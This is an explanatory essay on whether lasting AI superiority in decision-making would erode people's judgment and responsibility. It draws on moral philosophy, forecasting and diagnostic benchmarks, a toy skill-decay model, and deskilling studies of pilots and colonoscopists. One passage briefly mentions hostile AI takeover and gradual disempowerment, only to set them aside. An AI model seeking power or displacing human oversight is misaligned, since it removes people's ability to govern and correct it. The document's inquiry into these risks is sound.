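# Would lasting AI superiority erode people's capacity for judgment and responsibility?

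## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already advise people on medical and financial decisions, and in some tests they do better than the professionals they would advise. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked what would happen if machines became better than people at making most important decisions, and stayed better. One worry is that people would hand over their decisions, lose the ability to decide well, and become unable to take responsibility for what is done on their behalf. This worry rests on the idea, usually traced to Aristotle, that people acquire good judgment by using it.

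Suppose a hospital committee decides which patients go on the waiting list for a liver transplant. For ten years, an AI adviser has recommended a decision on each file before the committee votes, and outside reviewers have later compared both with how the patients fared. The adviser has been right more often than the committee. Nobody has tampered with it, and it serves only the patients' interests. Some members now wonder whether the committee still needs to meet.

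### Four things the committee could lose

The members have the status of moral agents, which means they can own their acts and answer for them. They also have the capacity to judge a difficult file well, and they exercise it when they work through a file and form a view of it. They have the opportunity to exercise it as long as the hospital's procedure leaves them something to decide.

People often group the opportunity to judge, the exercise of judgment and the capacity for it under "human agency", but losing one doesn't always mean losing the others. Consider a hospital committee that votes on an AI adviser's recommendations. If the hospital makes the recommendations binding, the members lose the opportunity overnight, but they can judge as well the next morning as they did before. If the hospital keeps the vote and the members approve every recommendation without reading it, they keep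 the opportunity and the capacity but stop exercising their judgment. Thirty years later, their successors may hold the same vote and debate every file at length without knowing what to look for. They would have the opportunity and go through the exercise, but lack the capacity.

Status is the hardest of the four to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* ties it to general powers that normal adults may have and that philosophers usually deny to animals and very young children. Someone who can no longer judge a transplant file still has those powers. But adults who have every power it requires can still lose the status if other people refuse to recognise it. Opportunity is much easier to remove, often without anyone choosing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* quotes John Danaher's 2016 warning about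 decision processes that "constrain and limit opportunities for human participation".

Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, from moral patients, to whom others can do good or harm. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet an agent, while adults are normally both. A good enough AI system could look after people very well as moral patients while leaving them less and less to do as agents. Statistics on health and income would not show this change.

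### Persistent superiority

Persistent AI superiority means that AI systems lastingly decide more reliably than people across most consequential matters, including new ones. "Reliably" means that the systems are right more often, though they can still make mistakes. Breadth matters because a chess program or a dose calculator leaves people free to use their judgment elsewhere, and the difficulty begins when they have nowhere else to use it. Duration matters because if the hospital expected the adviser's lead to vanish in five years, it would have an obvious reason to keep its members in training.

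AI superiority here means that AI decides better than people do unaided. If a committee and its AI adviser together did better than the adviser alone, the members would still have something to contribute, and much of the worry would ease.

The premise also depends on what "right" means. Reviewers can count how many patients are alive five years after surgery, but they can't determine that way whether the committee should have preferred a mother of 30 to a man of 60. Superiority across most consequential matters has to cover fairness as well as survival, so anyone who thinks questions of fairness have no correct answer will reject the premise for those questions.

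A further assumption is that the systems are well-meaning, in that they pursue what is good for the people they serve and neither deceive them nor seek power. This excludes hostile takeover, in which an AI system seizes control against people's will. Instead, people hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason. The result may come close to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people those institutions depended on. Real systems may not be this well-meaning, but the assumption isolates the losses that would occur even if they were.

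### Judgment and responsibility

Judgment is the ability to see what matters in a particular case and to decide well where no rule settles it. Working out a drug dose from a patient's weight is calculation. Turning down a candidate for surgery because the guidelines exclude anyone with an active infection is rule-following, at least when the infection is obvious. But suppose a candidate has missed four clinic appointments. This may mean that he will neglect his medication after surgery, or only that he has no car. A guideline on missed appointments does not help much, because someone still has to judge whether it was meant for cases like his, and a second guideline on how to apply the first would raise the same problem. Aristotle called good judgment about how to act *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. He thought that it concerned living well as a whole and that people acquired it through experience.

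A machine might reach the same verdict on the missed appointments in an entirely different way, for instance by extracting patterns from a million earlier files. Superiority is defined only by the verdicts, so a superior adviser may or may not judge in the sense that a good doctor does.

Responsibility also has several meanings. Suppose the committee turns the man down and he dies, and it then turns out that the clinic had been writing to his old address. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson distinguished two senses in which people might hold the members responsible. Attributability means that the decision shows something about the members' own values, such as contempt for patients who drink. Accountability concerns other people's demands on the members, and the members' liability to blame, sanction or a duty to repair. David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability,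 and Accountability* (2011), added answerability, which concerns a person's reasons. A member is answerable in the full sense if others can properly ask why she voted as she did and she can tell them.

Philosophers disagree about whether these are three kinds of responsibility or one. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, Angela Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is answerability for breaking an obligation to others. If Smith is right, people who ceased to be answerable would cease to be morally responsible at all. On Shoemaker's view, some responsibility would remain, because an act can reflect on a person's character even when she has no reasons to offer for it.

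Smith also requires less than the full sense of responsibility. On her account, a person is answerable if it would make sense to ask her for a justification, and she need not remember her reasons as long as she had some. A member who simply followed the adviser would then still be answerable for following it, but she might be unable to explain why this man should not have had a liver. The worry about AI concerns the ability to give that explanation. The member also has what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as prospective responsibility, the duties that go with a role, and one of those duties may be to stay fit to judge.

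### Who could lose what

A practised surgeon who stops operating may lose her skill through lack of use, which is called deskilling. She can still measure herself against her past performance and retrain. A child who grows up with the adviser may never acquire a skill because the occasions for learning it have gone, which is called never-skilling. This is harder to detect because there is no earlier, higher score to compare with, and the teachers who could have noticed the gap eventually retire. Either process counts as moral deskilling when the skill is one of moral perception, deliberation or choice.

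A people can lose the ability to govern itself even if its citizens remain individually shrewd, for example if they have no forum in which their views decide anything. A country can also govern itself tolerably well with many inattentive citizens, if enough officials, journalists and jurors are competent. Evidence that doctors lose a diagnostic skill is therefore only indirect evidence about children, and very weak evidence about parliaments.

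### The chain of steps

The argument that lasting AI superiority would erode people's capacity for judgment and responsibility has five linked steps. Each step has some support but could be wrong.

| Link | Why it might hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority leads to delegation | A committee that often overrules a better adviser will, on average, serve its patients worse | Law, distrust or the wish to decide for oneself keeps people in charge |
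| Delegation leads to less practice | Members who approve recommendations stop working through files | People practise on other matters, or on simulated cases |
| Less practice leads to weaker judgment | People learn to judge by handling cases | Judgment lasts without much use, or people learn it by studying the adviser's reasons |
| Weaker judgment leads to weaker answerability | Someone who cannot see what mattered in a case cannot explain the decision | People answer for their choice of adviser instead |
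| Weaker answerability leads to weaker self-government | Citizens who cannot assess reasons cannot hold officials to them | Voters can remove bad governments without expert judgment |

A long chain of steps is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of five steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). But some of the harms don't require every step. Delegation can damage answerability while everyone's judgment stays intact, if the members never learn why the adviser recommended what it did. It can also weaken self-government directly, if officials stop needing anyone's agreement. And weaker human judgment would widen the machines' lead, which gives people a further reason to delegate.

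Whether people who lose judgment also become less answerable for their actions depends on a philosophical dispute as well as on psychology. Many philosophers hold that a person is responsible only if she has moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Susan Wolf's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a contented sadist like his father. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, since his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. A generation that never learned to judge would have a far milder form of the same excuse. Attributionists hold even JoJo responsible, because they think it is enough that his acts express his attitudes. On their view, people could lose a good deal of judgment and remain just as open to blame.

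### How far the premise holds in late 2026

No test measures AI superiority across most important matters. The nearest substitutes are forecasting and medical diagnosis, where people weigh incomplete evidence and eventually learn the answer.

In forecasting, the best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best people. The platform Metaculus compares a team of ten AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, using a score on which zero is a tie. The bots scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots put about 18 per cent less probability on the true outcome than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of one per cent less. Four of the ten professionals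 still beat every individual bot. In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the contest covers only four months and that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, but it relies on human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes that baseline and also objects that models can copy market forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the answer, but the objection about copying deserves attention because one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation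 of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A system that repeats the crowd's forecast can be accurate without adding any information to it. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots, which removes part of this problem.

The diagnostic results favour AI more strongly, but the tests are further from ordinary practice. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of emergency cases, against 55 per cent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked only from written records, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In October Microsoft researchers published a test of a system that asks questions and orders examinations step by step. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) gives its accuracy as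 83.2 per cent on 304 published case reports, against 36.1 per cent for doctors, and 80.3 per cent on 325 emergency cases, against 46.8 per cent for doctors. In the published reports, the doctors were generalists facing highly unusual illnesses, and many would have consulted a specialist in ordinary practice. Another AI agent supplied the findings from existing files, so the system never had to take a history from a frightened or confused patient.

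These results make the premise credible for bounded questions with checkable answers. They do not establish it for open-ended work, in which a system has to act for months and recover from its own mistakes, or for decisions about fairness. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often a system fails badly on cases that a person would find easy, and a committee considering whether to stop checking its adviser needs that failure rate more than the average. Broad and lasting superiority is still hypothetical, but people can start delegating well before it exists, because they hand over decisions when they believe the machine is better.

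### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Writers on AI often call systems of this kind "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that the word misdescribes both the machines and people. She takes "superhuman" to mean "human, but more so", which requires having human powers to a higher degree, or having all of them plus others. A cheetah can outrun a sprinter, but we don't call it superhuman. Vallor holds that current AI systems have no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence, so a higher score on a set of tasks does not give them more of what people have.

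Vallor objects to a definition by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for whom superhuman AI "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". If beating people at a task were enough, she replies, the superhuman age would have begun with Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War. She thinks adding more tasks helps only if we assume that a human being is a versatile machine for completing tasks. When she put this to Bengio in public, he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why silicon couldn't perform the same computations. Vallor grants that the brain may compute. She argues that much of what people do, such as playing with a child, is not completing a task, and that talk of superhuman AI leads them to discount it.

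The objection succeeds against the word "superiority" but is weaker against the premise, which concerns only how often decisions turn out right. If following an AI adviser saves more patients than a committee's own decisions would, the committee feels the same pressure to defer whether or not the adviser understands anything. Her claim that the machines lack every inner feature of judgment is also contested, and accuracy scores cannot settle it.

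But if Vallor is right about judgment, people lose more by delegating than it seems. Bengio's view is that when the committee defers, the machine takes over the judging and does it better, whereas Vallor thinks the judging stops and the machine only produces a verdict. The man with the missed appointments may well get a more accurate decision without anyone having considered his case.

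## How judgment is built by practice and lost without it

A committee member who follows a machine's recommendation has not judged that file herself, whether or not the machine can judge. Doing this once makes little difference to her, but doing it for a thousand files might weaken her judgment. That worry depends on the claim that people become good at making decisions, and stay good at it, by making them.

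### The learning loop

Suppose a new member joins the transplant committee before the hospital has an AI adviser. She reads the file of the man who missed four appointments and has to notice what matters. She sees that all four fell on weekday mornings, guesses that he couldn't get away from work, and votes to list him. She shares responsibility for what happens over the next two years. If he stops taking his medication and loses the liver, another patient will have gone without one partly because of her vote. An older surgeon criticises her for giving so much weight to the appointment times without asking who would look after the man at home. It is too late to change the decision, but she can use the criticism when she reads the next file.

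Little of this remains once the adviser arrives and she only approves recommendations. She reads the recommendation first, so she tends to look for facts that support it, and she decides only whether to object. The patient still does well or badly, but she made no guess of her own for the outcome to confirm or refute, and she may reasonably regard the result as the adviser's. Colleagues have no reason to ask how she read the file unless she overrode the recommendation. She can still learn how far to trust the adviser, which is worth knowing but teaches her very little about patients.

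A conscientious member could keep most of the loop by writing down her own verdict before opening the recommendation. But she would then be deciding the case herself, which would take the time the hospital hoped to save.

### Aristotle and Mill on practice

In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. He adds that playing the lyre also produces bad players, which is why learners need a teacher. Repetition alone can entrench mistakes, so learners need criticism as well as practice.

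This raises a puzzle, because it seems a person must already be just to do just acts. Aristotle answers that a learner can do what a just person would do, perhaps because someone told him to, without yet doing it as a just person does. To act as a just person does, he must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. A committee member who approves a correct recommendation because of the adviser's record does the right thing as a learner does. This is fine for a learner, but a teacher wants his pupils to stop needing him, and a committee whose adviser is permanently better will never reach that point.

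In the sixth book, Aristotle explains why practical wisdom takes so long to acquire. Young people can excel at geometry, he says, but they don't seem to become practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases and they have not met enough of them. He also distinguishes practical wisdom, which prescribes what to do, from understanding (*synesis*), which only judges what someone else says about such matters. A reviewer who is good at spotting weak recommendations has understanding in this sense. Aristotle says that understanding is neither having practical wisdom nor acquiring it, so he would probably not expect reviewing to replace deciding.

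John Stuart Mill argued in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that someone who does a thing because it is customary makes no choice, even if the custom is a good one. He thought mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He granted that guidance might keep a person on a good path without his using any of these powers, but asked what that person would then be worth as a human being. He also imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

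Mill's claim that judgment is exercised only in making a choice is too strong. Medical students learn a good deal by watching surgeons decide, and most people have learned something from a friend's bad marriage. But the argument about AI needs only a weaker claim, that making decisions trains judgment in ways that watching and approving do not fully replace.

### Vallor on moral deskilling

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, turned this old idea into an argument about automation. Sociologists had written about deskilling since Harry Braverman's 1974 study of industrial work, which included machinists whose skills lost their value when factories bought automated tools. Vallor asks whether the same could happen to moral skills. In her example, an honest person wants to tell the truth and knows whom to tell, when, and how much. She learned this by telling the truth many times,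 at first with an honest person to copy. Having the skill doesn't make someone virtuous, since she may not bother to use it, or may use it for bad reasons. But without it, even a person who sincerely wants to do well will fail. If machines take over the practice that builds moral skills, people will lose the virtues that depend on them.

Vallor's main case is automated weapons. She accepts, for the sake of argument, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's prediction that robots will use lethal force with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, and without anger or fear. Soldiers would then no longer choose whom to target, when, or with how much force. Armies might keep a human "on the loop", able to veto the machine. She replies that this operator may have a fraction of a second to do so and may be watching dozens or hundreds of drones, with less room for discretion than an air traffic controller.

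More time would not solve the problem. In Vallor's example from cyber defence, an algorithm detects an intrusion and proposes a counterattack, and a person approves or rejects it. Vallor argues that to deserve the authority to overrule the algorithm, that person must have made decisions "of the very same or a similar kind" many times, with correction from people who already had the expertise. But if the algorithm has been making those decisions for years, nobody has had that training. The members of the transplant committee thirty years later would be in the same position.

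Vallor thinks it takes a great deal of moral knowledge to stop a military operation from descending into chaos, though she accepts that soldiers already make snap decisions in terrible conditions that do little to teach moral reflection. Not every officer needs that knowledge, but if no one in the chain of command has it, good rules of engagement won't help, because someone has to apply them.

She also denies that machines could serve as models for learners, because their response times and ways of processing information are too unlike ours. This was more convincing in 2013, when she had targeting algorithms in mind, than it is now that AI systems can give reasons in ordinary language. A learner might copy those reasons, at least if they actually produced the verdict.

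Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, discusses new media and social robots as well as weapons. New media don't make decisions for the user, but according to the ethicist Charles Ess (2025), Vallor's earlier work on social media showed that its design threatened patience, perseverance and empathy. People practise these in conversations they can't easily leave, and phones make leaving easy. Schuster and Lazar, in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, look at attention, the start of the learning loop. They treat paying attention to the right things as a moral skill and argue that recommendation algorithms can undermine it.

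*Carebots and Caregivers* (Vallor, 2011) argues that caring for someone has moral value for the caregiver, which ethicists will miss if they consider only how social robots affect the patient. A daughter who nurses her father has to learn when to insist that he eats and when to leave him alone. A robot that took over his care could deprive her of the chance to learn this. But a robot could also do the lifting and the night watches, so that she has the strength to go on caring for him.

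Vallor calls that second possibility moral upskilling. Computers freed many clerks from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and she thinks that whether a given technology deskills its users is an empirical question. Armies could use AI to show soldiers morally important features of a battlefield, or how far their habits depart from norms of restraint. She would automate decisions only where human judgment is gravely inadequate and leave the rest to people so that they get practice, because she doubts that textbooks or simulators can produce virtue. She isn't optimistic that this will happen, because market and cultural forces don't currently favour it.

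### Capacity-hostile environments and no-skilling

The soldiers in these examples lose their practice because an army has reorganised their work, and they could not get it back through personal effort. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, generalises the point to a few core capacities, which are to know and reason, to form relationships and act morally, to create, and to exert one's will. In Ferdman's view, losing these is never harmless, because using them well is part of what makes a human life go well. Losing a skill like basket-weaving may be harmless, since the weaver can put her time into something else.

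Her account of learning gives other people a larger part. A mentor shows the learner how to do something and why it is worth doing well, and over time the learner comes to share that view. People who have only used a capacity in a shallow way can't see what mastery would add, so they don't miss it. When enough people are in that position, learners have nobody to teach them or admire the result.

An environment is "capacity-hostile" when it gives people few occasions to use their capacities, and the damage is worst when it also discourages them from looking for others. Ferdman worries that AI could create such an environment by taking over writing, searching, planning and deciding all at once, whereas a washing machine takes over only one task. Her main example is the AI personal assistant. A person who makes her own plan chooses between options, fits the choice to her other commitments, and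 has to take responsibility if it fails. If she asks an assistant how to resolve a conflict with a friend and does what it recommends, she skips most of this and follows a plan instead of forming one. A good human mentor would at some point step back, but the assistant is always available. Ferdman thinks it unrealistic to rely on individual willpower, because only "virtuous superheroes" would keep refusing the help.

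Forming a plan and following one are less distinct than her argument requires. Someone who asks for a plan has already taken some initiative, and someone who rejects three drafts because they would humiliate her friend has used her judgment. The argument applies best to people who accept the first draft, and how many people do that is an empirical question.

Ess distinguishes people losing a skill (deskilling) from the next generation never acquiring it (never-skilling, which he calls "no-skilling"). He is mainly concerned with *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and he expects AI to replace human judges in a broad sense that includes referees and the civil servants who decide who qualifies for a benefit. He compares students who let ChatGPT summarise the reading and write the essay to Kierkegaard's schoolboys, who copy the answers from the back of the book and think they have cheated their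 teacher.

His essay is a forecast for 2035 without measurements, and he says he hopes to be mistaken. He also holds that AI systems, as currently designed, cannot fully replicate human judgment. His worry about no-skilling doesn't depend on that claim, because the schoolboys would learn nothing by copying the answers at the back of the book even if those answers were always right.

### An illustrative model

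A small model helps to show how much depends on the rates at which people learn and forget. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let S be a person's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of cases that she decides herself. In each period, say a year, her skill changes as follows:

S(t+1) = S(t) + a·p·(1 − S(t)) − d·S(t)

The term with a is learning, which grows with the share of cases she decides and shrinks as she approaches perfection because she has less left to learn. The term with d is forgetting, which removes the same fraction of her skill in every period. Her skill stops changing when the two are equal, at S = ap/(ap + d). The table uses a = 0.2 and d = 0.05.

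| Share of cases decided (p) | Skill in the long run | Expert after ten periods (starting at 0.80) | Beginner after ten periods (starting at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

After ten periods of deciding only one case in twenty, an expert still has nearly two thirds of her skill, but a beginner has acquired almost none. A hospital that tested only its senior staff would therefore discover late that its beginners were not learning.

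The model assumes that approving a case teaches nothing. If approving taught a fifth as much as deciding, members who decide one case in twenty would have a long-run skill of 0.49 instead of 0.17, about the same as if they decided five times as many cases. Their skill therefore depends heavily on whether they study the adviser's reasons or just sign.

In practice p is not fixed, because people decide how much to delegate partly based on their own skill. Suppose the hospital lets members decide every file as long as their skill is within 0.1 of the adviser's, and one file in twenty otherwise. With an adviser at 0.85, members at 0.80 keep all the files. Then the hospital installs a version at 0.95 and hands nearly all the files over to it, and after ten periods the members' skill has fallen to 0.51. If the adviser's score then dropped to 0.70, the hospital would still be right not to give the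 files back, even though the members would have outperformed that adviser at their original 0.80. The hospital has a good reason to delegate each time, but delegating lowers the skill on which it will base its next decision.

This feedback doesn't always end in collapse. If members keep a share of the files equal to their skill (p = S), their skill settles at 1 − d/a, or 0.75, because a small loss of skill reduces their practice only slightly. A threshold is more dangerous because a slight change in the comparison can move almost all the work at once. But even under the proportional rule, a complete beginner gets no files and so never acquires any skill.

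### Whether moral judgment fades with disuse

Aristotle would have resisted the comparison with manual skill in one respect, since he says in the sixth book that people can forget a state that consists only of reasoning but cannot forget practical wisdom. This is plausible for the part of practical wisdom that consists in caring about the right things, since people rarely forget that cruelty is bad. In the first book, however, he suggests that virtuous activities last because good people spend their lives in them continuously and so do not forget them. That reason would no longer hold if people handed most of those activities to machines.

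The parts of judgment probably fade at different rates. A surgeon ten years into retirement may care about patients as much as ever but no longer recognise the warning signs in a file, partly because treatments have changed. If judgment as a whole faded ten times more slowly than in the table (d = 0.005), that would protect people who already have it but do almost nothing for those who have yet to learn. At one case in twenty, the expert would stand at 0.78 after ten periods and would hardly notice a loss, while the beginner would stand at 0.09.

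There is little direct evidence on moral judgment. Ferdman cites healthcare research that links dependence on AI to declining ethical sensitivity, but experiments that give people AI help and then remove it can test diagnostic skill far more easily than moral judgment.

### Whether ordinary life supplies enough practice

Members who have handed over their files still settle their children's quarrels at home. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, thinks most of moral life takes place in everyday dealings like these. He compares moral life to flying. Pilots leave the uneventful stretches to the autopilot but handle takeoff and landing themselves, because those need the most skill and pilots must not lose that skill. Similarly, most people avoid lying and stealing without much thought and need their skill for the hard cases.

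Ferdman draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* to challenge the idea that people could safely delegate the easy decisions and keep the difficult ones. Bainbridge observed that people can quickly recall what they need in an emergency only if they use that knowledge often. If a machine does the routine work, people lose the practice they need to handle the exceptions left to them. Pilots may avoid this problem because they land often, but a committee that kept only its hardest files might see three in a year. However, Ferdman allows in *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem* that people may lose no skill when AI takes over repetitive tasks.

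It is also unclear how far practice at home carries over to work. A father who treats his three children fairly may not know how to compare two patients he has never met.

### The PRIO critique

Sigurd Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), thinks a good deal does carry over. In *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Hovd objects that Vallor has to treat military virtue as entirely distinct from other virtue. If courage in war is one form of courage, a decent person already has most of what she needs and only has to learn how it applies in war. And if only war could teach people to judge conduct in war, civilians could not oversee an army, and most soldiers would see too little combat to learn.

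Hovd tests this on Vallor's own example. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in what became known as the My Lai massacre. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, tried to stop the killing and landed his aircraft between the troops and the fleeing villagers. Thompson had learned a good deal about right and wrong before he went to war. Hovd points out that he had been a scout and an active churchgoer, and that his family in Georgia had denounced racism.

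The objection is stronger against Vallor's 2015 paper than against her 2013 one. In the 2015 passage that Hovd quotes, she says that soldiers can acquire these virtues only in real war. In 2013 she required only practice in similar decisions, which might include some from civilian life.

*Virtues and Rules in War* also gives reason to think that virtue can adapt to new conditions. It argues that fighting from a distance disrupts the martial virtues much less than some ethicists claim, and cites the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. But a pilot who chooses a target from far away is still exercising judgment, so her conduct shows that judgment can survive distance, not whether it would survive delegating the choice to AI.

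Hovd's own account of deskilling is that professional skill depends on the institution around it. When the NBA, the American basketball league, widened the lane near the basket from 6 feet to 12 and later to 16, for example, tall stars such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain lost some of their advantage without becoming worse athletes. Drone strikes required less money and fewer staff and carried less political risk than earlier air strikes, so the US government could carry out many more of them. Its lawyers defended them as no different in principle from earlier air strikes on enemy commanders. For Hovd, the increase in scale arguably changed what the government was doing, because whole populations now lived under armed aircraft. The pilots need not have lost any ability. He thinks ethical deskilling is most likely among military leaders, who are responsible for what the institution does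 as a whole.

He also sees little problem with ethical knowledge moving from professionals' heads into technology and procedures, as long as the institution still has it. This view separates two things that writers often call moral deskilling. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026), for example, defines the term as either the decline of people's capacity to judge or the removal of human ethical know-how from an area where it matters. A hospital could do the second overnight by dissolving its committee.

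The decline of individual moral abilities and institutions' redefinition of virtue can reinforce each other. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* treats the two as linked, for example through incentives. An army that promotes officers for agreeing with an AI system gives them little reason to develop their own judgment.

Hovd is right that an institution can become worse at ethics even if everyone in it stays as wise as before, and a theory about individual practice won't account for this. But institutions depend on people to notice that something has gone wrong. The leaders he worries about would need judgment to see that a thousand strikes can differ morally from ten. At My Lai the army's structure failed, and the resistance came from the character of one man, Thompson. A hospital that relied on its adviser and procedures for all its ethical knowledge would need someone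 like him when they were wrong.

His argument about Thompson also assumes that the rest of life stays the same. When one profession automates its decisions, its members can still draw on judgment from family, church or friendship. But lasting AI superiority would cover most consequential matters, and the assistants Ferdman describes already advise people on friendships and daily plans. In the model, someone who decides one professional case in twenty may have a p well above 0.05 because she makes many moral choices outside work. Those choices help her only if they resemble the ones at work and she still makes them herself.

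## What happens to skill when AI help is given and then removed

The most direct way to find out whether people lose a skill by relying on a machine is to take the machine away and test them. In the last few years, researchers have done this with doctors, programmers, school students and paid volunteers. The worry is older than modern AI and began with automation in factories and cockpits.

### Bainbridge and the automated cockpit

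Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, the source of Ferdman's point about routine work and emergencies, is about people who supervise automatic control systems in industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, but still leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Above all, operators have to take over when something goes wrong, which watching the machine has not prepared them to do.

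Bainbridge also saw that this problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated process have usually run it by hand, and they rely on that experience, which their successors will never have. A more reliable machine makes the problem worse, because an operator who steps in once in ten years hardly practises at all. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

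Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it could not show how much skill anyone had lost, but it gives some reason to expect that thinking skills fade sooner than manual ones.

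### Two studies of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. As part of a separate trial, the centres then used the tool on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4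 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

The study's main weakness is its before-and-after design, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

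One of the study's figures supports this suspicion. On days with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, less than the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had any AI. The difference could be chance, but a summary of 20 randomised trials gave reason to expect a rise of about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. But that would explain the Polish figures only if the tool had weakened doctors' skills so much that they did worse with it than they used to do alone. A change in patients or workload seems at least as likely.

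Even if the tool did cause the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have looked less carefully on days without the tool, and the researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The study had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to show whether this happened.

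A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor did one series without AI, a second with a detection tool and a third without it again. Six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the tool, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with the tool, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. The last figure overstates their improvement because those with high rates did most of the examinations in the third series. After adjustment for this, their final rate was about the same as their first.

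Unlike the Polish study, this trial observed doctors after they had stopped using the tool altogether, but it does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent. They also gained nothing from the tool while they had it, so they had little reason to rely on it. The 5-millimetre threshold also excludes the smallest growths, which make up much of the extra growths such tools help find.

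The less experienced doctors did not improve on this measure between their first and third series. The two series were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at that stage might be expected to get better in that time. Perhaps detection improves little after the first hundred examinations, or perhaps the doctors learned less because the tool found things they would otherwise have had to spot themselves. The trial cannot rule out either explanation because it had no group of beginners who worked without the tool throughout. A finding of no deskilling is therefore compatible with some never-skilling.

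Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, appraised only the Polish study on skill loss and concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the loss is. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* compares the Polish and Norwegian findings and calls them inconsistent. The two studies measured slightly different things, but their findings do not flatly contradict each other, because a true odds ratio of 0.8 would lie inside both confidence intervals.

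### Learning with an assistant that gives the answer

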